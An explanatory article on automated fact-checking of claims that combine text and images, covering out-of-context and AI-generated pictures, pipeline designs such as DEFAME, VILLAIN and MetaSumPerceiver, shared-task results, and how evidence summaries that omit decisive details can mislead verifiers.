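# Automated fact-checking of claims that combine text and images: how machine-written evidence summaries help or mislead the people who use them

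## What is being checked, and what does the person checking it need?

Fact-checking means establishing whether a public claim is true. Automated fact-checking uses software for part of this work. The software searches for relevant documents and pictures, summarizes what it finds and proposes a verdict. Most of these systems handle text alone (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2025, *DEFAME*), although people find a claim more credible when a picture comes with it and often take the picture as proof. Some newer systems check the words and the picture together. The output usually includes a short text, which may be all a busy person reads before deciding.

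In an invented example, a photographer in a river town took a picture in 2019 of a bus standing in brown water up to its windows. This week a storm hit the same town, and somebody posted the old picture with the words "Market Street this morning". A fact-checking system searches the web and finds four documents. A weather-service bulletin confirms heavy rain overnight, a local news story describes flooding in the low-lying streets, and a council notice lists Market Street among the closed roads. The fourth document is a page from the local newspaper's archive with the same picture, dated November 2019.

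The post is an image-text claim, a factual statement that words and a picture make together. Market Street did flood this morning and the photograph is genuine, so neither half is false alone. The four documents are the evidence. An evidence summary is a short machine-written text that condenses them, and an explanation is a machine-written argument for a conclusion. DEFAME, Braun and colleagues' research system, produces the two at separate stages. Its language model first summarises each search result, and writes a justification for the reader only after it has assigned a label. That label is the verdict, and the person who decides whether to accept the claim is the verifier.

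### Three kinds of visual falsehood

The flood photograph is an out-of-context image, meaning a genuine, unedited picture with a false account of what it shows or where or when it was taken. Other visual falsehoods use edited or AI-generated pictures. The distinction matters because the evidence that exposes one kind may not exist for another.

Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) note in *AMMeBa*, a large survey of fact-checked falsehoods led from Google, that forensic tools are useless against out-of-context images, because these tools look for irregularities in noise and compression and the images have not been altered. The verifier instead needs an earlier copy of the picture with a date, a place or a name attached. The usual way to find one is a reverse image search, which starts from the picture and looks for other pages where it has appeared. The evidence needed from that copy depends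 on the false claim, so the bus example requires a date, while a photograph of a celebration passed off as a riot requires an account of what the crowd was doing.

A verifier can see how a picture was edited by comparing it with the original. One example from Dufour and colleagues is a picture of a flooded subway to which somebody added a shark. If no original turns up, forensic traces can help, though screenshots and recompression tend to destroy them.

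An AI-generated picture has no original to find, so the verifier has to look for signs that AI made it. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 checks of confirmed or suspected AI content by the British charity Full Fact. Visible or audible glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, were the most common evidence and appeared in 68 of the checks. Fact-checkers also rely increasingly on invisible watermarks such as Google's SynthID, which some AI tools embed in the pictures they make. A watermark is strong evidence of AI involvement, but its absence proves little because many generators don't add one. Still, Full Fact was unequivocal about AI involvement in only 33 of the 112 checks, and called it almost certain, or used similar wording, in another 13.

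One post can need more than one kind of evidence. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a composite that set a photograph of Melania Trump beside one supposedly of Caitlyn Jenner. An invisible OpenAI watermark showed that the second picture was synthetic. The first was real, and the fact-checker traced it to the National Cathedral on 21 January 2025. Knowing how a picture was made also doesn't settle the whole claim. Most detectors, as *MIC* (2026) observes, address only whether a picture is AI-generated, and leave open whether its content fits the accompanying words.

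### How common they are

Braun and colleagues write that approximately 80% of the claims professional fact-checkers examine are multimodal, meaning that they combine text with another medium, and cite Dufour and colleagues for the figure. The original finding is narrower. Dufour and colleagues had 83 trained raters annotate about 136,000 English-language fact-checks published up to November 2023, and excluded those that had not found the claim false or misleading. They counted a claim as media-based if it would fail or be much weaker without the media. About 80% of the recent false claims qualified, but "media" included video and audio. By the end of the period, more than 60% of the media-based claims involved video, so less than a third of all the claims relied on media without video. The 80% figure is still a good reason not to rely on text-only systems, but it is a poor estimate of how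 many fact-checks concern a photograph with a caption.

A second often-repeated finding is that out-of-context media is the largest category of visual misinformation in 2026. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) state this in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, citing ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026). ImageWhisperer, a verification website, used an automated tally of 3,876 claims that 49 organisations had checked. Two of its labels, "old media new context" (603 claims) and "out of context media" (521), describe out-of-context material and together cover 1,124 claims, or 29% of the total. AI-generated images, AI-generated videos and deepfake videos account for 880 (23%), and edited images and videos for 243 (6%).

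So the ranking holds whether or not one merges the labels. It would not hold under a looser definition of AI content, because the site tags 1,229 claims as involving AI in some way, including fabricated screenshots. The most common single label is fabricated text, with 948 claims. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assigned every label and the sample depends on which search terms the site used. The report also contains no claims after May, although its stated period runs to 22 July.

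The ranking also depends on who picks the claims. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, collected 26,979 misleading posts with images from X, all of which had drawn a Community Note, a correction that other users write and rate. They used a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, to sort the posts by how the picture misleads, and judged 79% of a sample of its labels correct. The largest group, with over 7,000 posts, was "slanted" images, which give a biased or exaggerated impression of something real. Decorative pictures that play no part in the deception came second, and mismatches between picture and caption came third. Mismatches came first when the researchers applied the same method to a sample of professional fact-checks from Dufour and colleagues' data. Part of the gap comes from sampling, since that sample left out pictures that played no active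 role. But a misdated photograph is also easier to refute outright than a slanted one, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that published checks lean towards definitive cases.

AI-generated material makes up a fast-growing share of what fact-checkers examine. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% in a study period one year earlier. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026), a network that pools the work of fact-checkers across Europe, counted 252 articles on AI-made or AI-altered content among 1,605 fact-checks in December 2025, a record 16%. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe in September 2026. Anyone checking a flood picture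 now has to ask whether the scene is real before asking when the picture was taken.

### Three verdicts

Most systems give a claim one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) defines the task as predicting one of these labels, *y*, from a claim *c*, a set of textual evidence *E*ₜ and a set of visual evidence *E*ᵥ. In that paper *c* is a sentence, but for an image-text claim it must also include the picture. Some researchers add labels. Braun and colleagues' test set, for example, has a fourth, "misleading".

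As the formula shows, a verdict describes a claim in relation to a particular body of evidence. Suppose the search had missed the newspaper archive and returned only the bulletin, the news story and the road closures. All three are accurate and on topic, but none concerns the photograph, so the right label is "not enough information". "Supported" would be wrong, and "refuted" would happen to match the truth but would not be justified by the evidence found. "Not enough information" means here that the search has not yet found the picture's origin, so the verifier knows what to look for next. When the model in DEFAME returns this label, the system searches again, for up to three rounds.

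Researchers have few examples of this label, which applies to 21 of the 300 claims in Braun and colleagues' test set. One likely reason is that newsrooms drop some inconclusive investigations after initial research and never publish them, a practice Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe. A dataset built from published fact-checks leaves out these cases, so a system trained on it gets few examples of when to withhold a verdict.

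Withholding a verdict is useful when the evidence is insufficient. Users of X began asking the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether posts were true. DW reported that Grok then misidentified a current photograph from Gaza as an old one from Iraq, and Full Fact recorded in *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* that it also misdated a police video of a 2025 rally in Britain to 2020. In both cases Grok dismissed new images as old, the reverse of the error in the flood photograph example, and answering "not enough information" would have done less harm.

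### Who does the checking

Professional fact-checkers decide which claims to check and what to publish. Full Fact considers, among other things, whether a claim could damage people's lives, how widely it has spread and whether Facebook or Instagram users have flagged it. Checking pictures can require satellite imagery, calculations of the sun's angle and close knowledge of a language or place, according to *M4FC* (2025), which introduced a multilingual dataset of image claims. Because fact-checkers have to defend the verdicts they publish, they need the source link and date for each statement in a summary. They have little time for this. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 45.3% of organisations reported falling revenue in 2025 and only 22.6% called themselves financially sustainable.

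Paid crowd workers do small online tasks, such as rating a claim by giving it a label or a score. They usually haven't chosen the subject and don't know the town in the photograph, so a worker who is given an evidence summary has little else to go on. Researchers recruit crowd workers because they can supply many judgements cheaply. Borenstein and colleagues decided against using them to classify misleading posts because the task often requires knowledge of a specific language or political context, or other expertise.

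Ordinary social media readers decide whether to believe a post and whether to share it. The relevant measure is discernment, which is how well a person tells true claims from false ones. Jaidka and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate each item from 1 to 5 twice, once for how truthful it seemed (*T*) and once for how fake (*F*). The score for a false item is ½[(6 − *T*) + *F*], and for a true item ½[*T* + (6 − *F*)]. Someone who calls everything fake, with *T* = 1 and *F* = 5 throughout, scores 5 on the false items and 1 on the true ones. With equal numbers of each, that averages 3, the same as for someone who believes everything, so a tool that only makes people more suspicious doesn't improve this score. Jaidka and colleagues measured willingness to share separately, and only for false items.

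### Faithfulness and coverage

All of these people depend on two properties of the summary in front of them. Faithfulness is the degree to which its sources back everything in it. Coverage is the degree to which it keeps the source information that the decision requires. Suppose the system condenses the four flood documents like this:

> Heavy rain fell on the town overnight. Several low-lying streets flooded, and the council closed Market Street. The local newspaper has published the photograph of the bus.

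The summary draws on all four documents, and every statement in it is correct and faithful to its source. But it leaves out "November 2019", the only detail that settles the matter. Worse, its last sentence makes the page that refutes the post seem to confirm it, because a reader will naturally assume that the newspaper published the picture this week.

An unfaithful summary can do less harm than one that omits the date. If a summary wrongly dated the archive page to November 2018, the verifier would still reach the right verdict. Coverage therefore has little to do with how many facts the summary keeps. It could leave out the rainfall total and the list of closed roads without loss, as long as it kept the date.

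Omissions are also harder for a verifier to find than unfaithful sentences. Checking faithfulness means comparing each sentence with its source, which is tedious but possible. Finding an omission requires reading the sources in full, which is the work the summary is meant to save. If the summary omits decisive evidence against a claim and the verifier accepts the system's proposed verdict of "supported", that is over-reliance, meaning acceptance of a system's output when it is wrong. This can happen even if the verifier has checked every sentence of the summary against its source and found no errors.

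## How does a system get from a claim to a verdict?

Most fact-checking systems are pipelines. A full pipeline restates the claim, splits it into questions, searches by text and by picture, ranks and selects the evidence, condenses it, predicts a verdict and writes a justification. Each step works mainly with what the previous step passed on, so later steps rarely recover what an earlier one lost. If the search misses the newspaper's archive page, or the ranking step discards it, the date on that page will usually be missing from the summary.

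### A three-step pipeline from 2022

Early systems had fewer steps. *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (Yao, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes MOCHEG, a dataset first released in 2022 that divides fact-checking into three subtasks. Evidence retrieval searches a fixed collection of 91,822 web articles and 122,246 images for text and images relevant to a claim. Claim verification uses that evidence to give the claim one of the three usual labels. Explanation generation uses the claim, the label and the text evidence to write a paragraph justifying the label. The 15,601 claims come from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. They contain only text, and images appear only in the evidence, so MOCHEG doesn't test image-text claims.

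Retrieval worked poorly. On average, the top five text results contained about 20% of the passages that the fact-checkers had used. Yao and colleagues also tested how well people could judge claims from such results. They gave two annotators 50 claims with no evidence, with the retrieved evidence, or with the evidence that the fact-checkers had used (gold evidence). A claim counted as correct only if both annotators chose the right label. The scores were 20 with no evidence, 62 with retrieved evidence and 70 with gold evidence.

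The paper lists these as F-scores, which combine precision and recall, but given the scoring rule and the round numbers, they are probably plain percentages, equal to 10, 31 and 35 claims out of 50. A claim counts only if both annotators label it correctly, so random guessing among three labels would score only 11%, and a score of 20 isn't worse than chance. Retrieved evidence clearly helped, raising the count from 10 to 31. Gold evidence added only four more claims, too few to show how much improving retrieval would help. The annotators probably coped with the incomplete results because the search often returned passages similar to the ones it missed. Recall was 55% on a looser measure that gives credit for similar text. The annotators also read the evidence itself, so the test doesn't show how they would have done with a summary.

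Researchers still use MOCHEG, which was the main test set for *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* in April 2026. Its scores need to be compared carefully because Yao and colleagues prepared the data differently for each subtask, which produced three versions of the dataset, as *MEVER* (2026) points out.

### Restating the claim and splitting it into questions

The first step of a full pipeline turns a post into a statement that someone could check without seeing the post. "Market Street this morning" might become "This photograph shows a bus in flood water on Market Street on the day of the post". The typical failure is to leave out the picture. If the system restates the post as "Market Street flooded this morning", and the street did flood, the later steps can all work correctly and return "supported" without checking whether the photograph shows that flood.

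Test sets mostly hide this failure, because their builders restate the claims in advance. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *AVerImaTeC*, had annotators restate 1,297 real image-text claims from fact-checking articles by hand. The annotators also recorded details such as the speaker, date and place, and left out claims with manipulated pictures. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, had language models rewrite the claims for a larger set of 25,000, which grows every quarter. The original entries often gave away the verdict or omitted the picture. Both the annotators and the models could consult the finished fact-check, which doesn't exist yet when a system checks a new post.

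The next step turns the restated claim into questions to investigate. For the flood post, these might be when the photograph first appeared, where it was taken and whether Market Street flooded. AVerImaTeC stores its evidence as question-and-answer pairs, about three per claim, and 62.5% of the questions concern the picture. One claim says a photograph shows Kamala Harris with her parents. It takes two answers to refute this, the first dating the photograph to 2016 and a later one giving 2009 as the year her mother died.

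A system fails at this step when it doesn't ask the question that matters, such as when the photograph was taken. Still, better questions don't reliably bring better evidence. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, Cao and colleagues found that a system recovered more of the annotators' questions when it asked all its own at once (42%) than when it asked them one at a time and could react to the answers (33%). But asking one at a time recovered more of the annotators' evidence (22% against 15%). In *Take It All*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) removed the question step from their system, ADA-AGGR, and its overall score barely changed.

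### Searching by text and by picture

The search step takes the claim, the questions and the picture, and returns many web pages and images. Text queries find pages about the event, and reverse image search finds earlier copies of the picture.

Systems often choose the wrong tool. The baseline that Cao and colleagues built for AVerImaTeC could search the web or ask a vision-language model to answer from the picture alone. With one pair of small open models, it relied on the picture alone for 30% of questions. But a system can't tell that the photograph of the flooded bus is from 2019 just by looking at it. ADA-AGGR avoids the choice by running all its search methods on every claim.

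The right tool may also find nothing. For about 13% of images, the baseline's reverse image search returned no page from before the claim's date. Software can't read some of the pages that searches do find, such as Instagram posts. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, an overview of a public competition that used the dataset, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that only 64% of the 786,022 web addresses from their text searches for the test claims yielded usable text. A better model can write better queries, but it can't read a page that a site blocks or find a picture that no search engine has indexed.

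AVerImaTeC accepts only evidence published before the claim. Without this rule, a search could return the claim's existing fact-check, and the test would measure copying. The rule is imperfect because software estimates the publication dates of web pages, and for about 5% of the claims the annotators had to use the date of the fact-check instead. It also makes the test harder than real work in one respect, since a real verifier can use a page that appears after the post, such as a statement from the photographer.

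### Ranking and selecting evidence

Ranking reduces the pages to a short list, which in the shared task could hold at most ten items. A common first pass is BM25, a formula that scores passages higher when they share distinctive words with the query. Many systems then reorder the results with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings.

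Both methods favour passages that resemble the claim, but the passage that refutes a claim may not be the one that resembles it most. According to one MOCHEG claim, a US bill called H.R. 6666 gave $100 billion to organisations that test for COVID-19 but barred them from admitting unvaccinated people. The search returned a passage about the $100 billion but missed the sentence explaining that nothing in the bill would make testing or quarantine mandatory.

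Tariq and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *REVEAL*, describe a related mismatch. Claims tend to use neutral wording, they argue, while the evidence against them uses words such as "hoax" or "false". Their system, also called REVEAL, therefore runs four kinds of query. It searches for the claim itself, for the current question, and for the claim with debunking words added. It also has a language model invent the passage that ideal evidence might contain, and looks for real text that resembles it. Each document *d* then receives a combined score:

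Score(*d*) = Σ *w*ᵩ / (60 + *r*ᵩ(*d*))

The sum runs over the queries, *r*ᵩ(*d*) is the document's rank for query φ, and *w*ᵩ is the weight of that query. The weights are 3 for debunking words, 2 for the question, 1.5 for the claim and 1 for the invented passages, so the ranking strongly favours debunking. A document that ranks first for the claim and appears in no other list scores 1.5/61, or 0.0246, which is slightly less than the 3/121, or 0.0248, for a document that ranks 61st for the debunking query and appears in no other list.

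The results support the idea only in part. On 152 development claims, the invented passages raised the share of reference evidence found from 24.5% to 27.9%. The weighted merging then lowered it to 26.0% but improved the verdict score by about one claim. That isn't surprising for out-of-context images, since the archive page that exposes the flood post dates from 2019 and contains no word like "hoax", because nobody had made the false claim yet. The weights can also lead to wrong verdicts. One true claim was that Finland's Kummakivi rock had rested on top of another for 11,000 years. REVEAL found a source that gave 11,500 years and returned "refuted", an error that Tariq and Kementchedjhieva attribute to the debunking queries.

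### Condensing the evidence

The condensing step turns the selected documents into a summary, a report or a set of short answers. It typically fails by dropping the decisive detail, and the design of VILLAIN, the system that won the shared task, shows why this is hard to repair. As Jung, Yoon and colleagues explain in *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes one report on the text found for the claim, one on the text found through the picture, and one on how the texts and images relate. It then turns these reports into 20 question-and-answer pairs. The verdict step receives the claim and these pairs but not the original documents, so if the reports omit "November 2019", it cannot recover the date.

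Condensing the documents into reports also has benefits. When Jung and colleagues skipped the reports and passed the documents straight to the question step, the share of reference evidence in the output fell from 51% to 47% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 49% to 42% with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model. The reports probably help by separating a few useful sentences from a lot of irrelevant text. But this measure compares only the final answers with the reference evidence, so it can't be used to tell whether the search missed a document or a detail was lost in the reports.

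### Predicting and justifying the verdict

The verdict step takes the claim and the condensed evidence and returns a label. A typical failure is to treat material that doesn't address the decisive point as if it settled the matter. *Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* (2026) reports a case similar to the flood example, in which a genuine flood video carried a false claim that it was current. The system found evidence that dated the flood to 2019 but didn't use it, and labelled the claim true because the video did not contradict it. The system mislabelled 46% of false items when its visual check found the video and claim consistent, and 12% when it found a contradiction.

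A single label also doesn't show which part of a post is wrong. Rothermel and colleagues therefore split the verdict into four judgements: whether the picture is authentic, whether its stated context is right, whether the text is true, and whether the post omits important context. They score each one from −1 to 1. The flood photograph, which a single label would mark only as "refuted", would score well on authenticity and badly on context.

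The last step takes the claim, the evidence and the label and returns a written justification. It typically fails by producing a fluent argument for a wrong label. In training, Yao and colleagues rewarded their model for MOCHEG when a separate classifier could recover the correct label from its text. In testing, they gave the model whatever label the verification step had predicted. Training of this kind teaches a model to agree with the label it is given, even when the evidence contradicts that label.

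### Results of the FEVER-9 shared task

The shared task formed part of the ninth FEVER workshop, a meeting on automated fact verification, in March 2026. Its main score gives credit for a verdict only when the system also found enough of the right evidence:

Score = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ] · 1[*e*ᵢ ≥ 0.3]

Here *N* is the number of claims, *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted label for claim *i*, *y*ᵢ is the correct one, and *e*ᵢ is the share of the reference evidence that the system found. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. With about three pieces of reference evidence per claim, matching one is often enough to meet the evidence condition, even if it isn't the decisive one. For the flood post, a system could meet the condition by confirming that Market Street flooded, miss the date of the photograph, and still get full credit for guessing "refuted".

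The evidence condition is still necessary because 92.8% of the claims in the development set are refuted. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore beat VILLAIN, which labelled 90.8% correctly. VILLAIN's score fell to 63.4% when the evidence also had to pass the threshold. The test set is somewhat more balanced, with 78.1% refuted. Its results were as follows.

| System | Main model | Share of reference evidence found | Score |
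|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN (team HUMANE) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.536 | 0.546 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.463 | 0.537 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.270 | 0.256 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.277 | 0.236 |
| fv | not reported | 0.163 | 0.159 |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.171 | 0.114 |

The top two systems work quite differently, but their scores differ by three claims out of 352. VILLAIN writes reports and also reloaded unreadable pages in an automated browser, which added 24.4% more text evidence about the claims' wording. ADA-AGGR uses a single question, collects up to five text passages and several images, and has the model discard images it classifies as irrelevant. The third-placed system, described in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), needs just one model call per claim and one reverse image search per picture.

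The ranking doesn't show which design is best, because the teams also used different models, and the choice of model greatly affects the score. On the development set, ADA-AGGR scored 0.453 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.290 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Models from late 2026 would probably raise all of these scores, at least where the systems can access the evidence.

The systems did worst when they should have withheld a verdict. On the 21 or so test claims with the correct label "not enough evidence", VILLAIN scored 0 and ADA-AGGR 0.05. The scoring rule explains some of this, since a correct label scores nothing without matching evidence. But the dataset paper suggests that judgement is weak too. Even with gold evidence, the Gemini 2.0 Flash baseline correctly labelled only 52% of such claims and none of the claims with conflicting evidence.

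Small differences in the table mean little, because a language model checks whether a system's evidence matches the reference, and its scores correlate only weakly with human ratings. When Cao and colleagues had participants rate how well the evidence covered the reference, the correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. For VILLAIN's evidence, which contained only text, it was 0.06. Some reference evidence included images that the raters often considered unnecessary.

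A model may also remember a claim from its training data. Cao and colleagues compared scores on claims from before and after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends. VILLAIN scored 0.53 on the earlier claims and 0.73 on the later ones, but there were only 22 later claims. Rothermel and colleagues used a much larger set and found that performance dropped on claims published after the models' training data ended. The shared task therefore doesn't rule out that remembering claims helped the models.

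### How DEFAME plans its searches

In DEFAME, the system by Braun and colleagues, a vision-language model reads the claim and a growing report, then decides which of four tools to use next: web search, image search, reverse image search, or a geolocation tool that estimates the country where a picture was taken. Each search returns up to three pages. The model adds a summary of any useful results to the report and discards the rest. It then reasons through the evidence, notes any gaps, and chooses a label. If the evidence is insufficient, it plans another round and avoids searches it has already tried.

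One test claim was that a picture showed Slovak prime minister Robert Fico being dragged into a car after being shot. GPT-4o without search refuted it for lack of evidence. DEFAME, using the same model, found reports from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera and correctly supported the claim. It also disregarded its geolocation tool, which had suggested Poland or the Czech Republic.

With GPT-4o, DEFAME labelled 59.2% of MOCHEG claims correctly. The previous best system, MetaSumPerceiver, which uses a model trained to summarise evidence, scored 48.6%. DEFAME also scored 70.5% on AVeriTeC, a set of text-only claims, and 83.9% on VERITE, which tests whether pictures and captions belong together. On Braun and colleagues' own 300 claims, nearly all newer than GPT-4o's training data, DEFAME scored 69.7%, while GPT-4o without search scored 35.2%. Repeated searching accounts for much of DEFAME's result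 on MOCHEG, where accuracy fell to 47.7% when the researchers allowed only one round of searching.

Braun and colleagues also collected 185 human ratings of reports on 36 claims, comparing DEFAME with GPT-4o reasoning step by step without search. The two did not differ significantly in coherence, but raters found that DEFAME's reports justified their verdicts better. These ratings don't establish that the reports helped anyone reach the right verdict, since a rater who sees only the report can't notice what it left out.

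DEFAME's repeated searches help only when the model detects that something is missing. Among 119 errors, Braun and colleagues found cases in which DEFAME returned "supported" as soon as it found any picture that matched the text, even if it wasn't the picture in the claim. The flood post could lead to this mistake, because a search for Market Street may well return a genuine picture from this morning.

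In October 2026, *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* still treated DEFAME as the best system that works without extra training. But training can make up for a smaller model. In *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to use verification tools. This raised its accuracy at identifying where a post's falsehood comes from, from 34.3% to 70.4%, close to GPT-5.5's 71.8% on the same test.

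### How errors accumulate

An illustration with invented numbers shows how losses build up along a pipeline. Suppose a system retrieves the evidence it needs for 80% of claims. The decisive detail survives summarising 90% of the time, and the verdict step reads it correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all three succeed is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, or about 65%.

This multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Real claims probably violate this assumption, since an obscure photograph with a badly written source page may be hard to find, summarise and interpret. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the overall rate rises to 80%, and if they never overlap, it falls to 60%. None of these figures is the accuracy of the verdicts, because a system can also guess the right label, for example by answering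 "false" when most of the claims are false.

In this example, raising retrieval to 95% would lift the total to 77%, while perfect reading would lift it only to 72%. It is less clear which step most needs improving in practice. Tariq and Kementchedjhieva argue that the bottleneck is often the evidence, not the model's reasoning. Cao and colleagues' AVerImaTeC results seem to support this, since the Gemini 2.0 Flash baseline scored 0.82 with gold evidence and at most 0.17 with its own searches. But gold evidence passes the threshold automatically, so the comparison overstates how much better evidence improves the verdicts.

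Systems also misread evidence when it is easy to find. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a test with document collections so small that almost any search succeeds. A single search retrieved complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, yet some verdicts were still wrong. In one case, the system retrieved the sentence that settled a claim about what a holiday honours but still gave the wrong answer. Letting a model decide whether to search again multiplied the number of model calls without improving accuracy. DEFAME, by contrast, gained from further searches because its first round often missed evidence. When a system misreads evidence it has already retrieved, a verifier can still catch the error if the summary includes the decisive sentence.

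## How is a model trained to write a summary for fact-checking?

A model's training partly determines whether its summary includes the sentence that decides the claim. VILLAIN and DEFAME use general-purpose models that follow written instructions and have no special training in summarising evidence. A developer can also train a model for the task by scoring its summaries and adjusting it to produce more like the highest-scoring ones. The clearest example is *MetaSumPerceiver* (Chen, Tang and Thomas, 2024), which takes a claim, documents and pictures, and writes a short text with the evidence that bears on the claim. As in MOCHEG, the claims contain no pictures.

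Its components are now dated. A vision-language model from late 2026 could read the same documents and pictures without most of these components. The training method is less dated, and some systems from 2025 and 2026 use versions of it.

### From documents and pictures to a first summary

MetaSumPerceiver first turns its inputs into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. BART, an early language model, encodes the claim and the documents. The system splits long documents into chunks of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, encodes the pictures.

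The next step, called attention, picks out the parts of the pictures that matter for the claim. For each word of the claim, the system scores how well every part of every picture matches it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the picture embeddings. If the claim mentions a bus, the part of the picture with the bus should get a large weight. The system then joins the result to the document embeddings. In the published equations, the claim affects the summariser's input only through attention, so it influences what the model takes from the pictures but doesn't select passages from the text.

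A network called a Perceiver then compresses the combined input by comparing each item with a fixed number of slots. Standard language models compare every item with every other item, which takes a great deal of computation for long documents. If there were 10,000 items and 500 slots, for example, a Perceiver would make 5 million comparisons instead of 100 million, and doubling the input would only double that number. But all the documents have to fit into the same slots, so a small detail such as a date may get lost.

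Before any training on claims, the system learns to write ordinary summaries. Chen and colleagues used Multi-News, a collection of news articles grouped by story, with a human-written summary for each group. The model learns to predict the human summary by minimising the loss −Σ log *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the probability it gives to the human's word at position *t*. For the flood post, the resulting general news summariser would probably keep the rainfall and the road closures but might well drop the date of an archive picture.

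### The reward

Reinforcement learning is meant to correct this. The model writes a summary, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. In the best-known version, the scores come from people or from a model trained on people's ratings. Chen and colleagues instead used an entailment model, which classifies whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They trained this model, a version of DeBERTaV3, on 763,193 pairs of texts. It classified 90.3% of pairs correctly on one standard test, but only 57.9% on another designed to be difficult.

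The entailment model reads the summary and the claim, and gives a probability to each of three labels, which correspond to supported, refuted and not enough information. The reward is

*r* = P(correct label) − ½ Σ P(wrong label)

The paper's notation leaves some doubt about which wrong labels the sum covers. If it covers all of them, and *p* is the probability of the correct label, the wrong labels share 1 − *p*, and the reward becomes

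*r* = *p* − ½(1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 0.5

A summary with *p* = 0.7 gets a reward of 0.55, and one with *p* = 0.4 gets 0.10. The reward is zero at *p* = ⅓, the chance of picking the correct label at random. Because *r* always rises with *p*, subtracting the wrong labels' probabilities doesn't change how this part of the score ranks summaries. It only gives this part more weight relative to the other two.

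One of those is a conciseness score, *q*. A second language model, Mistral, reads the summary and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how factual, clear and short it is. Mistral sees neither the sources nor the claim, so it can't check the facts against anything. The other is a penalty for drifting from the pretrained summariser. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the two models' word probabilities differ. The total is

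*r*ₜₒₜₐₗ = (*q* + *r* − 0.2 × KL) / 2

Suppose KL is 0.5 in both of the cases above. A summary with *p* = 0.7 and a conciseness score of 0.5 earns (0.5 + 0.55 − 0.1)/2 = 0.475. A summary with *p* = 0.4 and a conciseness score of 0.95 earns the same amount, (0.95 + 0.10 − 0.1)/2 = 0.475. A high conciseness score can therefore offset a large loss of useful evidence.

### Claims written by a language model

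This training needs many claims with known labels. Chen and colleagues generated them with Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, using the human-written summaries in Multi-News. For each summary, they asked the model for ten claims that the summary supported, ten that it contradicted and ten that it neither supported nor contradicted. The resulting dataset, Multi-News-Fact-Checking, has 1,291,168 claims and 111,905 images from the original articles.

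The labels are noisy. When the researchers had Llama 2 relabel the claims, it returned the intended label 72.2% of the time on average, and only 64.2% of the time for claims that the summary neither supported nor refuted. Human raters gave 60 of the claims an average quality score of 3.61 out of 5.

The published examples concern James Holmes, the gunman in a 2012 cinema shooting in Colorado, who had mailed a notebook to a psychiatrist. All ten false claims contain the word "not", as in the claim that Holmes did not mail the notebook. A model could learn to label claims as false from that word alone, but a real false claim like "Market Street this morning" contains no such clue. Some labels also conflict, because the dataset labels as open the claim that Holmes intended to harm the psychiatrist, but labels as false the claim that he did not intend to.

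### What the training achieved

On MOCHEG, MetaSumPerceiver reached an F-score of 48.6, against 44.0 for Yao and colleagues' earlier system. In this best setting, the summaries drew on both text and pictures, and Llama 2 labelled each claim after reading its summary. The system correctly identified 51.2% of supported claims (its recall for that label), 37.2% of claims without enough information and 32.4% of refuted claims. It missed about two in three refuted claims, as random choice among the three labels would. Its "supported" labels were much more reliable, with 88.2% of them correct.

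The paper also gives an accuracy of 55.6% for this setting, which can't come from the same test as the three recall figures. Accuracy is a weighted average of those figures, so it can't be higher than all of them, as 55.6% is. The F-score looks more reliable, because the listed precision and recall figures give an average F-score of 48.2 across the three labels. But DEFAME's 59.2% is the share of labels it got right, which is a different measure, so the gap between the two systems is uncertain.

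Some of the gain over the earlier system may come from how the two systems assign labels, since Yao and colleagues' classifier relied on fixed thresholds. A fairer comparison uses the same model to read every summary. On Multi-News-Fact-Checking, Llama 2 reached an F-score of 43.7 with MetaSumPerceiver's summaries and 38.3 with those of PRIMERA, a general summariser for sets of documents. On FEVER, an older set of text-only claims, its accuracy was 62% with MetaSumPerceiver's summaries and 42% with PRIMERA's. Training on claims seems to have made the summaries more useful to a model. The conciseness score contributed little on MOCHEG, where the F-score without it was 48.2.

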